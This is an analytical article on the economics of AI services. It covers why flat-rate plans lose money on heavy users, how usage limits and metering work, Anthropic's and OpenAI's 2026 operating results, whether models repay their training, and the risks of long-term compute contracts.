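A developer can also cover its costs because someone else bears part of them. Microsoft reportedly rents machines to OpenAI at below-market rates, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). Even market rents may be too low to repay the companies that build data centres. Rosenthal cites a Financial Times calculation of returns on AI investment from 2025 to 2030 that counts revenue but not running costs. Even without those costs, only Amazon's return is positive, at 7.2%, while Microsoft's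 is −9.2% and Oracle's −35.6%. If rents doubled from $4 to $8 an hour, K3's estimated cost would rise to about 50 cents, as much as Moonshot charges for the same tokens.

The prices of open-weight models also don't show whether sales will ever pay for training. Wickham mentions that K3's training may have cost several hundred million dollars, which Moonshot's investors have paid. If it cost $300 million and Moonshot keeps $0.25 per million tokens after serving costs, Moonshot would have to sell 1,200 trillion tokens to recover the money, as many as Fireworks processes for all its customers in 48 days. If other providers served the model and paid Moonshot 30% of the price of $0.50 per million tokens, they would have to sell 2,000 trillion. In either case, the tokens would have to be sold before a better model replaced K3.

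## Why do flat-rate plans lose money on heavy users?

Rosenthal and Zitron took their evidence of subsidies from flat-rate plans, where the case is much stronger. A developer earns the most from subscribers who use a plan least and can lose money on those who use it most.

In a made-up example, 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them ask a few questions a day and cost $5 each to serve, while ten run coding agents and cost $150 each. Revenue is $2,000 and costs are $1,950, 77% of which come from the ten heavy users. If five light users leave and five heavy ones replace them, costs rise to $2,675 while revenue stays the same.

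| What happens | Light users | Heavy users | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan starts at $20 | 90 | 10 | $2,000 | $1,950 | +$50 |
| Heavy users replace five light ones | 85 | 15 | $2,000 | $2,675 | −$675 |
| The seller then raises the price to $27, and 30 light users leave | 55 | 15 | $1,890 | $2,525 | −$635 |
| The seller instead keeps the price and limits each user to $60 of cost | 85 | 15 | $2,000 | $1,325 | +$675 |

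A flat price appeals most to the customers who cost the most to serve, which economists call adverse selection. Raising the price barely helps here because it drives away the light users, whose fees were subsidising the heavy ones. A usage limit works better, though the seller still loses $40 a month on each heavy user.

Existing subscribers can become heavy users too, since another request costs them nothing. People who type their own questions are limited by their time, but an agent can work all night. Flat fees suit ordinary software because one more user costs the seller almost nothing. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* gives margins of 78% for Salesforce and 90% for Adobe, and notes that an AI company must run the model again for every query.

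### How much use a plan buys

In a June 2026 test cited by Rosenthal, SemiAnalysis used every OpenAI and Anthropic subscription plan up to its weekly limit. Codesota (2026) lists the results for all six plans. The last two columns below show how much of the allowance a subscriber can use before the developer loses money, if tokens cost 25% or 10% of their list price to serve.

| Plan | Monthly price | Most use at list prices | Break-even at 25% | Break-even at 10% |
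|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% | 50% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% | 50% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% | 25% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% | 29% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% | 29% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% | 14% |

The 25% column matches the break-even points that SemiAnalysis published and that TechSpot and Tom's Guide (*'The math doesn't work'*) reported. Those points therefore depend on SemiAnalysis's assumption that tokens sell for four times what they cost, but the heaviest users would be unprofitable under any plausible assumption. OpenAI would break even on a fully used $200 plan only if tokens cost it 1.4% of the list price.

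Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, used a tool called ccusage to price 30 days of his own coding work in May. At list price, he used $1,200 of tokens on a $100 Anthropic plan and $980 on a $100 OpenAI plan, and he describes himself as only a moderately heavy user. If serving tokens costs 25% of list price, his use would have cost Anthropic about $300 and OpenAI about $245. At 10%, it would have cost them $120 and $98, so both companies would have roughly broken even.

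Dobrushskiy, in *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)*, tracked 80 coding tasks that agents carried out on their own. He estimates that the weekly limit was worth about $523 at API prices on the $100 plan and $1,100 on the $200 plan. Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)*, the fuller version of his analysis, converts these to about $2,250 and $4,730 a month. The figure for the $100 plan is close to SemiAnalysis's, but the figure for the $200 plan is 59% of SemiAnalysis's. Anthropic may have changed its limits between the two tests, or the tasks may have used them up differently.

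These figures overstate the developer's loss because they use the price of tokens, not the cost of producing them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* reports an internal analysis by Cursor, which makes a programming tool, that found a subscriber to Anthropic's $200 plan could use $2,000 of compute a month in 2025. A second person familiar with such analyses put the 2026 figure at about $5,000. Alderson argues that the $5,000 is almost certainly the list price of the tokens. Inference providers were selling open-weight models that he considers comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 for about a tenth of Opus's price. At that rate, the heaviest users would each cost Anthropic about $500 a month, so it would lose $300 on each of them instead of $4,800.

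Alderson's estimate is probably too low, because it assumes Opus is about the same size as those models. If Opus 4.6 cost as much to run as Wickham estimates for the larger Kimi K3, serving tokens with a list price of $5,000 would cost about $1,500. List prices also overstate lost sales, since few people who pay $200 a month would pay $5,000 for the same tokens.

Most subscribers use far less. Alderson cites Anthropic's figures that the average developer on Claude Code, its coding agent, uses about $6 of tokens a day at list prices, and that 90% stay under $12. At $6 a day, a developer uses $180 of tokens a month, which would cost Anthropic $18 to $45 to serve at 10% to 25% of list price. A $100 plan would easily cover that, but a $20 plan might not. People who use Anthropic's enterprise plan for work other than coding cost less still, averaging under $75 a month, according to Rijo (2026)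 in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

### Limits, resale and credits

Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025 and said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A separate allowance, which resets every five hours, stops subscribers from using too much of the available capacity at once, and the weekly limit caps the total loss on each of them. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Anthropic can lose at most about $1,800 a month per subscriber on the $200 plan.

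Customers also dispute usage limits because the limits define what they have bought. In June 2026, users filed a proposed class action alleging that the Max 5x and 20x plans give far less than five and 20 times the use of cheaper plans, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. In September, *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* (Tate, 2026) reported a new class action over how Anthropic advertised its top plan. Measurements of the limits conflict. SemiAnalysis found exactly the advertised multiples, while Dobrushskiy found that the 20x plan allowed only about twice as much weekly use as the 5x plan, instead of four times as much.

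A developer can relax its usage limits when it has more machines. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. According to Willison, Anthropic said the deal would let it raise the limits on Claude Code.

A large, cheap allowance also tempts people to resell it. Someone who resold all $8,000 of tokens from a $200 plan at a quarter of list price would take in $2,000 a month. The buyers would often have paid metered prices otherwise, so the developer would lose money on the subscription and lose those metered sales too. Developers therefore ban unauthorised resale. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to Claude Code subscribers and to companies that buy through cloud platforms or authorised resellers, and Anthropic may limit or end the access of anyone who breaks it.

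In early 2026, Anthropic also stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans to run Claude through other companies' tools, such as OpenCode and OpenClaw. These tools can use up an allowance much faster than a person typing, and Anthropic cannot adjust them to make better use of cached input. According to the blog TokenKarma (2026), Anthropic then planned, from June 15, to charge metered prices for requests sent by scripts, while subscriptions would still cover interactive work. Customers on the $200 plan would get $200 of credit towards the scripted requests. Anthropic reversed the plan, but its larger subscriptions now include monthly credits for its programming interface.

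Usage credits let a seller keep a flat fee for ordinary use and charge for the rest by the token. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Fable 5, its most expensive model at the time. It planned to include the model in subscriptions only until June 22, 2026, and to require credits after that unless it found enough spare capacity. Anthropic suspended the model days after its launch, so it never properly tested the arrangement.

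Businesses lost their flat rates sooner. In August 2025, Anthropic's enterprise seats included enough use for a typical working day. Anthropic says it switched in November to $20 a seat plus metered prices, though many customers learned of this only when they renewed their contracts. In April 2026, OpenAI began charging for its coding agent, Codex, by the token instead of by the message. Willison concludes that by then large companies were paying list prices for Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, while individuals kept their much cheaper plans.

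Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that Anthropic's customers faced surging costs and had grown sceptical of the prices, but that Claude Code kept its lead. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Willison considers the story overblown, because Uber had set the budget in 2025, before coding agents became good enough for heavy use.

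### Why coding tools moved to metering

Flat rates are harder for application companies to offer than for model developers. When Cursor's customers use Claude, Cursor pays Anthropic close to list price. Alderson estimates that a heavy user who might cost Anthropic $500 would therefore cost Cursor about $5,000. In June 2025, Cursor replaced the fixed number of requests in its $20 plan with $20 of use at the model developers' metered prices. Customers complained of unexpected charges, and in July Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

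The Decoder reports that Cursor was still losing money on its consumer plans in early 2026, although its business plans were profitable. According to The Information, some start-ups, including Cursor, count part of their inference spending as marketing, which raises their gross margin.

GitHub Copilot followed on June 1, 2026. GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference. Microsoft paused new sign-ups for its individual plans shortly before the announcement, according to Neowin's *It's official* (2026).

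GitHub kept its monthly prices but changed what customers get. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, and the $39 plan includes $39, which customers spend at the model developers' list prices. At November's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, $10 would pay for nine of the 20-step agent tasks described earlier, or one 100-step task with 55 cents left over. Code completions, which suggest the next few words or lines as a programmer types, are still included and use no credits.

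GitHub softened the change for some customers. Businesses on the $19 plan got $30 of credits a month from June to August, and those on the $39 plan got $70. Individuals who had paid for a year kept the old system until their plan expired, though GitHub made each request to the more expensive models use up more of their allowance.

Businesses can also share credits among their staff. In a company with ten people on the $19 plan, one programmer could spend $100 while the other nine spent $10 each. Under the old plan, GitHub's light customers helped pay for its heavy ones. Now a company's heavy users draw on credits their colleagues leave unused, and GitHub no longer loses money if the share of heavy users grows.

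### What free use costs and how it might pay

Free users do not pay even a flat fee. PitchBook (2026) estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion on inference for 910 million free users, or about $3.20 each, but notes that OpenAI does not disclose the figure. Outside estimates of OpenAI's inference costs often combine free and paid use. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute for both groups while GPT-5 was its main model.

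Company accounts do not settle the matter either. OpenAI reported $7.5 billion in direct costs and $5.73 billion in sales and marketing for 2025, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Only $527 million of its $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft went under sales and marketing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. That is less than a fifth of PitchBook's estimate, so if OpenAI counted free use as marketing, little of the compute for it can have come from Microsoft.

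Advertising is one way to cover the cost. At $25 per thousand views, the price Rijo uses, each ad view brings in 2.5 cents. A 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.045 cents at the list price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, so one ad view would cover about 55 answers. On Google's Gemini 4 Argon at October's prices, it would cover fewer than three. If Argon also generated 10,000 reasoning tokens, Google would need more than four ad views to cover one answer. Advertising can therefore support free use of small models much more easily than free use of the best ones.

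OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in an annualised $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualised rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

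The $2 billion rate would cover about 70% of PitchBook's estimate, and the $3 billion rate would just cover all of it. But a shopping holiday is a poor guide to a whole year. The comparison also leaves out the cost of selling ads, and the number of free users has probably grown since PitchBook made its estimate.

The other way is to turn free users into subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million consumer subscribers, or about 5.6% of the weekly total. PitchBook estimates that 41% of subscribers leave within a year. At that rate, a subscriber stays for about 29 months on average and pays $585 on a $20 plan. If half of that is left after the cost of serving the subscriber, it covers about 90 free users for a year.

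OpenAI would then need the free version to bring in about 10 million new subscribers a year. It already has to sign up about 20 million a year to replace those who leave. If half of those new subscribers would not have joined without trying ChatGPT for free, free use would pay for itself even without ads. This result depends heavily on the assumed margin, and cheaper plans would raise the number of subscribers needed.

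### When a seller might choose the loss

A developer may accept losses on heavy subscribers to win market share, to get people into the habit of using its products, or to collect data, as Meta does with its cheaper metered rate. TechSpot notes that subscriptions have been central to user growth, so cutting them back risks slowing it. Individual plans may also lead to metered sales, since a programmer who learns to use an agent on a $100 plan at home may persuade an employer to buy it at list price.

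The loss pays off only if customers stay when the seller starts charging more. In the invented plan, the seller loses $130 a month on each heavy user, or $1,560 in a year. Suppose it then switches them to metered prices at four times cost, and they cut their use to a third. Each now pays $200 a month and costs the seller $50, so the seller recovers the year's loss in a little over ten months. If half of them leave, recovery takes nearly 21 months. If everyone stays but competition has pushed the price down to twice the cost, it takes 31 months.

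Habit may do little to stop customers from switching coding tools. Bratton describes many companies moving to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often in place of GitHub Copilot or Cursor. However, Claude Code kept its lead after its prices rose for businesses, so customers may accept higher bills for a product they think is better. A company that uses cheap plans to gain market share may also have to keep its product ahead of its rivals'.

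Falling costs could also make a plan profitable without a price rise. If the cost of serving the invented plan's 85 light and 15 heavy users fell by two-thirds, from $2,675 to $892 a month, the seller would make a monthly profit of $1,108. But subscribers tend to offset such savings by moving to better models and giving their agents longer tasks.

An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic to replace subscriptions entirely with usage-based pricing. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* still listed Pro and Max, along with a newer plan, Ultra, for people who need more than Max allows.

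## Do model developers make a profit?

A developer can sell tokens for more than they cost to serve and still lose money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of about 3 cents for each dollar of revenue, and OpenAI had an operating loss of about $1.35 for each dollar.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, and its amended prospectus of November 2, *S-1/A-1*, includes the third quarter. The sale closed on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is still private. Its 2025 figures come from audited accounts that Zitron reported, and its 2026 figures from investor documents that journalists have seen or heard about. Amounts are in billions of dollars unless stated otherwise.

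| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | worse than −8 | 13.1 | −20.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 | −9.3 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 | 6.7 | −12.3 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 | 10.0 | −13.5 |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue figures come from the prospectus, as reported by Sacra. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million for the third. Subtracting those two results from Anthropic's nine-month loss of $1.26 billion gives the first-quarter loss.

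OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) gives OpenAI's figures for 2025, and *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

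In 2025, Anthropic lost at least $1.74 per dollar of revenue, more than OpenAI's $1.60. A year later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12 times as high, and it roughly broke even. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the same year. Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, but its total loss kept growing.

Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter because of an unusual charge of about $2 billion for matching its employees' donations to charity, which cost it no cash at the time. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. Anthropic's own adjusted margin of 15% also leaves out pay in shares. Leaving that out is harder to justify, because a company that stopped giving its staff shares would have to pay them more cash.

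Commentators have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same accounts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing the $3.9 billion in cash its operations generated in the first half of the year. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) counts only one profitable quarter in the last seven.

### Why the net losses are so much larger

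Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, more than 80 times its operating loss. According to Sacra, $94.3 billion of the net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion and the lender can exchange the loan for shares currently worth $1 billion. If the company's value quadruples, those shares are worth $4 billion. The company has to record the extra $3 billion as a loss because it now owes the lender something more valuable, even though it has not paid anyone. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, and this increase produced most of its net loss.

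Revaluation accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, although Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, blames computing costs for most of the loss. When a lender converts its notes into shares, existing shareholders bear a cost because they own a smaller part of the company, but that cost is unrelated to whether tokens sell at a profit. Mowshowitz adds that the notes have in effect already turned into shares.

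OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, about $40 billion more than its operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the difference to the same kind of revaluation.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic measures its progress by what it calls compute efficiency, its revenue divided by all its spending on compute and infrastructure, including training, research and serving customers.

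| Period | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about $0.40 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | just under $0.70 |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.72 |

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives the earliest figure, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the one for late 2025. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is calculated from the nine-month total of $18.8 billion.

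If a company earns more than $1 of revenue per dollar of compute, its sales cover the whole compute bill, including the cost of training models that are not yet on sale. It can still lose money because it has other expenses. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $7.7 billion on things other than compute, so it needed $1.78 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even.

Price cuts account for only a small part of the fall from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic estimates that lower prices and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the ratio would have been $1.78. The rest of the fall came from the compute bill, which rose 78% while revenue rose 47%, partly because Anthropic rented expensive machines on short-term contracts. The ratio also falls when a developer expands its research ahead of its sales, so one quarter's ratio isn't enough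 to tell a weaker business from a larger investment.

### Why the two companies' figures do not match

OpenAI's usual measure is gross margin, which 张 puts at 42% for 2025 and 39% for the first quarter of 2026. The 39% isn't comparable with Anthropic's $1.72, because gross margin excludes research costs and Anthropic's ratio includes them.

OpenAI and Anthropic can be roughly compared by their revenue per dollar of compute in the first quarter. OpenAI had $5.7 billion of revenue, $3.5 billion of direct costs and $8.6 billion of research and development costs. If all of those costs were compute, its revenue per dollar of compute would be 47 cents. But some of the research money pays salaries, and if only half of it is compute, the figure rises to 73 cents. Anthropic's figure was about $1.40.

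OpenAI's gross margin also depends on how it accounts for free users, who cost it about $2.9 billion by PitchBook's estimate. In 2025 its direct costs were $7.5 billion, which gives a margin of 43%. If those costs include all free use, the margin on paying customers alone was about 65%. If OpenAI instead books all free use as marketing, counting it as a direct cost would lower the margin to about 20%.

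This may be why published margins for OpenAI disagree so much. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives an adjusted margin of 33% for 2025, down from 40%. Where's Your Ed At's *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* cites a leaked figure of 48% for 2025 and a margin of 10% for 2024. A reader comparing figures from different articles cannot tell whether OpenAI's business changed or the margin was just defined differently.

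Outsiders can only estimate a range for Anthropic's gross margin. If all of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter went on serving customers and it had no other direct costs, its gross margin would be 42%. The real figure is probably well above that. Tunguz's *Revenue per Megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million and has brought Anthropic as much as $50 million. At $5 of revenue for each dollar spent on inference capacity, the gross margin would be 80%. Serving customers would then account for $3.4 billion of the third-quarter compute bill, leaving $6.5 billion for research and training. But Patel was describing a peak, so 80% is closer to an upper limit than an average.

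For sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay, while OpenAI sometimes counts only its own share. Lorica reports that the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If that percentage held in the third quarter and the platforms kept 20%, which is an assumption, Anthropic's revenue after the platforms' cut would have been about $15.3 billion instead of $17.0 billion, or $1.55 per dollar of compute instead of $1.72. The operating loss would not change.

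On any of these definitions, Anthropic was near break-even in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI was spending more than twice what it earned.

### Does each model repay its own training?

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have interpreted such losses more hopefully. Exponential View's *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* summarises their argument that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development, but the company spends more than the surplus on the next big model.

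Dubach gives Amodei's example. A model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. Its successor costs about ten times as much. If each model earns twice its training cost in the year after the company trains it, the company's accounts look like this, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
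| 1 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |
| 4, if costs rise tenfold again | 20,000 | 100,000 | −80,000 |
| 4, if costs stop rising | 20,000 | 10,000 | +10,000 |

Each model in the table earns twice what the company spent on it, but the company's losses grow tenfold a year until training costs level off. Amodei thinks costs could level off when larger models run into physical or practical limits, after which developers would collect the profits from their last generation of models.

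The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. Only the gross profit can repay the training, so the revenue a model needs is

*cost of developing the model ÷ gross margin*

At a gross margin of 50%, a $100 million model needs $200 million of revenue to recover its cost, so the model in Amodei's example would only break even. At OpenAI's 39%, it would need $256 million, and at the 10% that OpenAI reportedly had in 2024, $1 billion. At 80%, it would need $125 million. The claim is therefore much easier to believe of a company with a high gross margin.

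Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, objects that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 even without the cost of training. This does not quite refute the claim about individual models, since the $2.2 billion loss also reflects staff, sales and other expenses. But training was not the only cause of the losses. This was still true in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's gross profit was $2.2 billion and its remaining costs, excluding research, were about $2.9 billion. The company would have lost about $700 million even with no research.

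Anthropic's recent accounts do not fit the claim either, but for the opposite reason. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue covered the cost of its current models, of training new ones and of everything else. Over the first nine months, its compute bill was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier and its revenue was 13 times as high. The pattern of growing losses appears only if spending on the next model rises faster than sales of the current one, and in 2026 Anthropic's spending did not.

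### The economics of GPT-5

Epoch AI tested the claim on OpenAI's GPT-5, with help from Exponential View. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's accounts, so they estimated revenues and costs from press reports, leaks and Altman's public remarks. They treated GPT-5 as OpenAI's main model for four months and asked whether it earned back the company's research and development spending from the four months before its launch.

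It probably did not. Aigazine gives the revised estimates as about $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of inference compute, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion, or a third of revenue. FutureSearch cites a margin near 30% from the same work. Epoch AI concludes that this gross profit was too small to cover the cost of the earlier research, even before other expenses.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts support that conclusion. Besides direct costs and marketing, it spent about $20.8 billion on research, administration and other expenses, an average of $6.9 billion every four months. If at least a third of that $6.9 billion went to research, OpenAI spent more on research in four months than the $2 billion that GPT-5 earned.

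The result depends heavily on which costs are counted toward the model. Du's highest estimate for training a single model is $400 million, which GPT-5 would have earned back five times over. But a developer has to run many experiments, some of which fail, before the final training run. OpenAI's total research spending in the four months before launch is a better measure of what it cost the company to stay in business, though it includes some work that also went into later models.

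Epoch AI gives that overlap as one reason GPT-5 may still have been a good investment. Some of the research probably helped with GPT-6, which may earn far more. A strong model also attracts customers and makes it easier to raise money for the next one. These benefits are hard to measure, and they are worth little if later models also fail to repay their costs.

### When models last a shorter time

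GPT-5's short life is a large part of the problem. A model's commercial life is the period when it earns most of its revenue, and it usually ends when customers move to a newer model. If a developer spent $6 billion on a model that then brought in $2 billion a month at a gross margin of 60%, the monthly gross profit would be $1.2 billion, and the developer would need five months to recover the model's cost.

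Competition may also force the developer to cut the price. Most estimates suggest that use grows about as fast as prices fall, so suppose a 25% cut leaves revenue at $2 billion a month. The developer then has to produce a third more tokens for the same revenue, and its monthly gross profit falls to about $930 million. The table shows the model's total earnings after its development cost, in billions of dollars.

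| Commercial life | Original price | Price 25% lower from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −1.2 | −2.3 |
| 6 months | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 12 months | +8.4 | +5.2 |

In 2026, models' commercial lives were closer to those at the top of this table than to those at the bottom. According to Lorica, more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the six months before September. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in early July and the first GPT-6 models about 11 weeks later, and by November it was selling GPT-6.2.

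A model's short life does less damage when customers move to the same developer's next model, because the company keeps the revenue. GPT-5's customers did not all leave when OpenAI replaced it. The successor then has to repay its cost from the extra revenue it brings, not from its total sales. If a new model costs $6 billion and raises monthly gross profit from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, the extra $300 million a month repays the cost in 20 months. If the developer would have lost most of its customers to a rival without the new model, nearly all of the $1.5 billion a month depends on it, and the model repays its cost in about four months.

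Each model can therefore earn back its cost on paper without improving the company's position. It does so only by keeping business the developer would otherwise have lost, and the developer has to make the same investment again a few months later.

### When growth slows

A growing developer uses current sales to pay for its next model, so it depends on future sales being much larger. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. To explain the slowdown, Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that growth may have paused briefly or that demand for products such as Claude Code may be nearing its limit. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that revenue may not grow at all.

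The effect on profit is easy to calculate from the third-quarter accounts. Suppose that Anthropic's compute bill doubles from $9.9 billion to $19.7 billion a quarter, which is plausible because it has already committed to pay for far more machines. Suppose also that its other costs stay at $5.7 billion, not counting the donations. The quarter's result would then depend on how much revenue had grown in the meantime, in billions of dollars:

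| Growth in revenue | Revenue | Costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.9 | 25.4 | +8.5 |
| 47% | 24.9 | 25.4 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 21.2 | 25.4 | −4.2 |

If revenue keeps pace with compute, Anthropic earns a margin of 25%. If revenue grows by only a quarter, the company loses 20 cents per dollar of sales, even though it has not cut prices and customers are buying more. OpenAI is less able to absorb a revenue shortfall because it already makes a large loss. According to 张, OpenAI's internal forecasts put break-even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

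A developer whose growth slows could spend less on research. If Patel's peak figure held on average, about $6.5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending went on research and training. In that case, halving that spending would have turned the operating loss into a profit of about $2.7 billion. Lorica warns that such savings might be only temporary, because they would give competitors an opening. When most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a developer that stops releasing new ones could lose much of its business within a year, unless its rivals slow down too.

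## How do model developers rent compute, and who bears the risk?

A developer whose sales slow usually cannot return the machines it rents, because it committed years in advance to pay for them. The companies that own the machines have often borrowed to buy them. Their contract with the developer determines who loses money if rents fall or the machines stand idle.

### Kinds of contract

The most flexible contract is hourly rental, which the developer can stop at any time. The developer can also reserve capacity for months or years at a lower price. Most large reservations are take-or-pay contracts, so the developer owes the rent even if it doesn't use the machines. In a looser kind of commitment, the developer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years and pays the difference if it falls short. In an equipment lease, it rents particular machines for a fixed term, often while another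 company runs the building that houses them.

In this invented example, a developer needs 1,000 chips for three years. It can rent them by the hour, initially at $4 per chip-hour, or sign a three-year take-or-pay contract at $2.50 per chip-hour. The table shows the total cost in millions of dollars.

| What happens after the first year | Hourly rental | Take-or-pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 105 | 66 |
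| The hourly rent rises to $6 | 140 | 66 |
| The hourly rent falls to $1.50 | 61 | 66 |
| The developer needs only 300 chips | 56 | 66 |
| The rent falls to $1.50 and the developer needs only 300 chips | 43 | 66 |

The last row is the dangerous case, and it is plausible because weak demand for AI would both lower rents and leave machines idle. A developer with a take-or-pay contract would then pay $23 million more than it would by the hour. If it rented by the hour, the chip owner would receive $23 million less than under the contract, which is why owners charge more for that flexibility.

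A take-or-pay contract protects the owner only if the customer can pay. A lease also carries the risk that the machines will be worth less than expected when it ends. That loss falls on whoever owns them then, or on anyone who has guaranteed their value.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The largest contracts give Anthropic very different ways out:

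| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft commits a serious breach, or fails to deliver part of the capacity |
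| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2026 into 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They average about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. Google and Amazon have the right to collect any shortfall.

Anthropic is also starting to lease computing equipment itself under a programme called Anthropic Direct, while partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The five-year equipment leases come to $125.2 billion before interest. By the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases of all kinds that had not yet begun, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the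 year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, so Anthropic could owe money for a site long after its first chips are out of date.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or terminable. Some of these contracts depend on a supplier finding a building or a loan. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the compute provider Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the first 12 months, so most of the near-term bill is firm.

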